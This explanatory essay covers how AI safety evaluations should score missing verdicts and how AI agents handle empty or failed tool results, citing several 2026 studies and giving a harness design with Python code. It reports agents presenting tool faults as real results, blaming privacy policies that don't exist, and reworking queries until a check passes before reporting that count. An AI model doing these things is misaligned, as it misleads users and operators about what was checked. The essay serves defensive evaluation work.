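Comparing models only on the questions that all of them answered can change a model's score even when its answers stay the same. When Foster and colleagues did this with the human scores, their main set shrank from 222 questions to 187. Fable's score rose from 72.3% to 73.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 64.4% to 63.4%. If one model leaves a question blank, every other model loses its score on that question, even if it answered well. In a safety evaluation, one model whose filter blocks the most dangerous prompts could remove those prompts from the comparison for every model.

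A fixed denominator prevents a model from raising its score by skipping hard questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, therefore counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing answers as wrong. This rule also penalizes some sensible responses. When the researchers removed the images from some questions, models in the GPT-5 family sometimes replied that the figure was missing, and those replies were counted as wrong.

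The cautious way to score a missing verdict in a safety evaluation is to count it as a miss when testing a check and as a harmful reply when testing a model. But a model that returned nothing because of a network fault hasn't done anything harmful, so the cautious figure works better as a worst-case bound than as the headline result.

### When the judge gives no answer

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes a small language model for Brazilian Portuguese. The researchers used another language model to score its answers to a standard set of questions, six of them about safety. This judge refused to score two of the six, whatever the answer said. Each refusal arrived as a normal reply with HTTP status 200, and the evaluation left the item out. The safety average therefore came from four questions instead of six, and the researchers had to correct eight earlier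 reports.

With so few questions, two missing scores can change the average a lot. If the judge gave each of the other four answers 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, the reported average would be 9.0, but the average for all six could be anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3. Running the same judge again wouldn't help, because the refusals depended on the question and not on chance. A different judge or a person would have to score those two answers.

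A judge may also refuse to label a reply because of what the tested model wrote. Suppose 40 of 500 replies are harmful and the judge refuses to label the 15 worst. A script that drops those 15 would report 25 harmful replies out of 485, or 5.2%, when the true rate is 8%. The evaluation would be least reliable for the most dangerous model, because that model would cause the most refusals.

Other recent evaluations have handled missing labels in different ways:

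- *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) tests models that look up documents before they answer. A judge sorted 4,065 refusals by reason, but 4% of its outputs were empty, and the researchers counted these as "other". When they read replies in that category, they found that most could be safety refusals. The count of safety refusals is therefore probably too low.
- *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, counts three empty replies as safe refusals and leaves disputed cases out of its main rate. It states both rules, so a reader can recalculate the rate with the three replies counted differently.
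- *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to train models to refuse more selectively, reports an audit that found 112 missing score files for one benchmark and 109 for each of two others. The researchers show the affected results only where the required scores exist.

When files are missing, leaving the result out is better than averaging the files that remain, because a reader can see the gap. The comparison between the remaining results could still be skewed, though, if the scoring program crashed more often on one kind of model, and the gap alone doesn't show why the files are missing.

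### What an evaluation report should state

A reader needs enough information to recalculate the result under a different rule. For the model in the worked example, after the second attempt at the cut-off prompts, the report could contain these entries:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| All outcomes | 500 prompts: 42 harmful replies, 378 refusals, 70 blocks by the output filter, 10 empty replies |
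| Cause of each missing result | The logs confirm the 70 blocks. The 10 empty replies remain unexplained after three attempts. |
| Judge | Labelled all 420 readable replies |
| Scoring rule | Blocks count as safe for the product and as unknown for the model. Unexplained empty replies count as unknown for both. |
| Bounds | Product: 8.4% to 10.4% harmful. Model: 8.4% to 24.4% harmful. |
| Safeguards switched on | The provider's output filter at its default setting, no input filter |
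| Proof that they worked | A known-bad test after every 50 prompts, blocked 10 times out of 10. A known-good test each time, passed 10 times out of 10. |

An evaluation of a check should report outcomes separately for harmful and harmless prompts, because a missing verdict can count as a catch on a harmful prompt and a false alarm on a harmless one. If the judge left any items unlabeled, the report should identify them so that readers can see whether the missing labels cluster on the most serious items.

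If two models' bounds overlap on a measure, the report shouldn't rank them on it without a good reason to prefer one scoring rule. For example, another model with no missing replies and a harmful rate of 12% would do worse than this one as a product, because this model's upper bound as a product is 10.4%. The test can't show which model behaves better without its filter, because 12% lies between this model's unfiltered bounds of 8.4% and 24.4%.

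The 70 blocks show only that the filter worked at some point. If all 70 came from the first 200 prompts, the filter may have failed after that. Testing the filter with a known-bad prompt at regular intervals would show roughly when it stopped working, and the researchers could then repeat only the prompts after the last successful test.

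## What AI agents do with an empty result

When a program treats a missing verdict as clean, the cause is usually a careless line of code. An AI agent can make the same mistake without a coding error. It may call a scanner, a policy service or a database itself, and the reply often goes straight into the language model's input as text, which the model then interprets.

Suppose a company's agent publishes documents, and its instructions tell it to scan each one for customers' personal data first. It sends a file to the scanner and gets this back:

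```
{"status": 200, "findings": []}
```

A scanner may return an empty list of personal data because the file contains none or because it couldn't open the file. If the agent treats the empty list as a pass and publishes the file, no person or other program will have read the scanner's reply. One test can expose a faulty parser because it makes the same mistake every time, but a model may handle an empty list correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next.

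### How often agents take nothing for an answer

In July 2026, Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, gave agents 12 stand-ins for business tools, including a transaction ledger, medical records and an audit log. Every stand-in returned a status of 200 with one of four faults: an empty list, a null value, an unexplained error code where the data should be, or a record that contained only an identifier. Singh tried 30 routine requests with each fault on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3 models. Of the 480 runs, 84 ended in errors, mostly because the agent kept going until it hit a limit. Another language model sorted the other 396 answers:

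| What the agent told the user | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Presented the fault as a real result ("fabrication") | 56.6% |
| Admitted that the tool had returned nothing usable | 43.2% |
| Blamed a policy that didn't exist | 0.25% (one answer) |

"Fabrication" here covers both a balance of $0 that no tool returned and "no transactions found", which is a fair reading of an empty list because a working ledger would return the same list for an account without transactions. The 56.6% therefore overstates how often the models invented facts. For a safety check, though, "nothing found" is the wrong conclusion to draw from a fault. One of Singh's requests asked whether a company had any open compliance violations, and an agent that answers "no" because the list was empty reports a clean result when the check returned no verdict.

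Stricter grading gives lower figures. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used tasks with known answers and counted a fabrication only when the agent asserted something wrong or unsupported. They tested four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4. In one experiment they broke the same tool call in three ways:

| What the tool returned | Fabricated answers |
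|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | 35.2% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% |
| A statement that the data was unavailable | 16.0% |

Partial data misled the agents most. In one run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. By analogy, a scanner that lists two problems from the first half of a file could be more misleading than one that lists none.

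Whether the tool reports its failure also matters. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions that only a tool could answer, and made every tool call fail. It counted an answer as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the tool's reply couldn't support or invented a reason for withholding the value. None of the answers were dishonest when the reply had the status "error". When the status was "ok", 8.1% were dishonest after an empty result and 45.3% after a reply with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value.

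Invented policies became more common in Singh's experiment when the system prompt mentioned safety. After Singh added an instruction to put privacy and data security first and not to share restricted information, the share of answers that blamed a nonexistent policy rose from 1 in 396 to 15 in 380 (3.95%). Nine of the 15 were about medical records. In one, the agent said that privacy and security protocols prevented it from retrieving a patient's allergies, when the tool had just returned nothing.

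An operator who reads such a refusal in a log would think a safeguard had worked and wouldn't look for a broken tool. But there were only 15 answers, the models were already old in 2026, and Singh ran each request only once per condition, so the rate for a current product could be quite different.

### Why asking again rarely helps

A careful agent could try again after an empty result. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September on live commercial services, including one that searches for people by job and employer. A search there for the seniority "vp" at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 people. The same search for "vice_president" found nobody because the service doesn't use that term, but the service still returned status 200 and no error.

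The researchers gave 12 language models ordinary questions and let them call such a service up to four times. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with a reply containing zero rows. The agents tried another search term in only 11 of those, and none of the 11 found anything. One agent tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the service's term was "it".

In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that there were no matches, and in 12% it made up a figure. Most of the answers included some caution, but in 28% of the runs the agent said without reservation that there were no matches.

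The service accepted 18 departments, but its documentation gave only one example, "executive". When Li and colleagues put the full list into the tool's machine-readable description, failures on that field fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. The same fix would suit a policy service that expects "self_harm" and finds nothing for "suicide". Its developers should list the permitted categories and have the service reject all others.

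The zero-row problem may depend heavily on the service, since the same experiment produced no silent empty results on services from two other suppliers. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services, but they published the data for others to check.

### A warning or a rule

If agents can't reliably spot a bad reply, the software around them could flag it. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports a November test of whether flagging is enough.

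The first test sent requests with plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored the filter and returned the unfiltered count with a status of 200, the HTTP code for success. ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, reported 2,921,148 records when the correct count was 4,225.

The researchers then built a catalogue of 400 invented records and asked seven openly available models to count the records that met certain conditions. The catalogue had one of six silent faults, such as ignoring a condition. The harness, which is the code that runs an agent's tool calls, tested each count with extra queries. The researchers varied what it did when a count failed the test:

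| What the harness did | Wrong answers, average | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers when nothing was broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no test) | 74.0% | 32% to 87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the model | 70.1% | 19% to 87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% to 59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% | 0% to 3.7% | 84.9% |

SilentGuard, the system that withholds the count, also rejects any answer that uses an untested count. The warning alone barely helped. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it and gave the number anyway.

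The problem persisted in newer models. With the warning, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. With SilentGuard, all three GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers at most 1.4% of the time. The researchers did most of these runs on an internal platform at Genentech, a biotechnology company that doesn't allow them to release the logs.

A rule in code works only if the code has evidence of the fault. Dip and colleagues also had a language model judge each count. In some runs the judge saw only the reply, and in others it also saw the results of the extra queries. The figures are the shares of wrong answers:

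| What the judge saw | Judge advised the agent | Harness blocked what the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Only the reply | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The reply and the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

SilentGuard rarely finds the right number when the API is broken. In 95.8% of the faulty runs, the answer was that the count couldn't be determined, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. This may frustrate someone who needs the number, but "no verdict" is the right answer for a safety check when the scanner is broken. SilentGuard also missed more faults of kinds it wasn't designed for. In a test of the harness without a model, wrong counts fell only from 61.1% to 24.5% on six fault types that the researchers wrote later.

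Sethi and colleagues got a much better result with a prompt that told the model to begin its answer with a line saying whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. In their experiment, however, the fault was usually visible in what the retrieval returned, such as a null value or unreadable text. Dip and colleagues' false counts looked normal, as an empty list of findings does, and a prompt that urged caution left 73.3% of answers wrong.

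The status line takes little effort to add and is probably worth including, but it can't replace a test of the scanner. Sethi and colleagues' questions all involved failed calls, so their results don't show how often a model would write "FAILED" above good data. When the model left the line out, almost half of its answers were fabrications, so a program that reads the line should treat a missing line as a failure.

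### Checking a count with two more queries

SilentGuard withholds a result only if it fails an exact check, which is a test that any correctly working API must pass. For a count with several conditions, the harness takes one condition and asks for the records that don't meet it. The two counts must add up to the count without that condition:

count(A and B) + count(A and not B) = count(A)

Suppose a catalogue contains 250 samples that passed quality control, of which 90 are from tumours. An agent asks for the number of tumour samples that passed, and the harness sends the other two queries itself:

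| Query | Working API | API that ignores the tumour condition |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, tumour | 90 | 250 |
| Passed, not tumour | 160 | 250 |
| Passed | 250 | 250 |
| Do the first two add up to the third? | Yes | No, they make 500 |

The filtered and unfiltered counts are both 250, which is suspicious, but they would also be equal if every sample that passed came from a tumour. The query for samples that aren't from tumours shows whether that is the reason, because a working API would then return 0 and the two filtered counts would add up to 250.

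The check can pass even when an invalid search term causes the empty result. In the people search, "vice_president" matches nobody, so if "not vice_president" matches everybody, the numbers still add up. Only a list of accepted terms would catch that mistake. The check can also fail on a working API if some records have no value for the condition, or if the data changes between queries.

### Making an empty list of findings mean something

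All of these studies tested tools that return data, such as counts, balances and customer records. None tested a content filter or a safety scanner, so applying their results to safety verdicts is an inference. Agents might do worse with a scanner, because a scanner normally returns an empty list for a harmless file, whereas an empty customer record looks odd. But they might do better if their instructions explain what a complete scan looks like.

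The sum can't be used directly here, because nobody knows in advance how many findings a file should produce. A team can get round this by adding a secret, harmless word to the scanner's blocklist, like the "quartzmarmalade" used to test output checks, and having the harness append it to every text before scanning. A working scanner then always returns at least one finding. If it returns only the planted word, the text is clean, but an empty list means the scan gave no verdict.

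In Python, with a scanner that reports the matching text for each finding, the rule could look like this:

```python
def scan(text):
    findings = scanner(text + "\n" + PLANTED_WORD)["findings"]
    real = [f for f in findings if f["match"] != PLANTED_WORD]
    if real:
        return "flagged"
    if findings:
        return "clean"        # only the planted word
    return "no verdict"       # not even the planted word

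def publish(text):
    try:
        verdict = scan(text)
    except Exception:
        verdict = "no verdict"
    if verdict != "clean":
        return "Not published: " + verdict
    send(text)                # without the planted word
    return "Published"
```

The agent can ask to publish a text, but the code determines whether it gets published. This works only if the agent has no other way to publish, such as a general tool for running commands.

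The function also scans the exact text it sends. If the agent did the scanning, it could get a pass for a shortened version and then publish the full one. Dip and colleagues saw something similar when their harness accepted only tested counts but left the rejected count visible. The agents often kept changing the query until its count passed, then reported that count as the answer to the original question. This accounted for 130 of the 266 wrong answers in that version.

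Because the planted word comes last, it also exposes a scanner that stops partway through a long text. For a PDF, the harness would have to add a page containing the word. A blocklist word doesn't test the classifiers, so the team still needs its regular known-bad inputs.

The method is unsafe with a scanner that returns only one finding per text. If that finding is the planted word, a real problem goes unreported and the code publishes the file. Before relying on the method, the team should scan a text that contains both a known problem and the planted word, and confirm that the scanner reports both.

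When the scan fails, the agent receives "Not published: no verdict" instead of an empty list. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that most agents would report this honestly, but in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment 16% of answers were fabrications even after an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. So an agent may still tell its user that the file was clean. The file stays unpublished either way, but anyone who needs to know whether a scan took place should read the harness's log, not the agent's summary.
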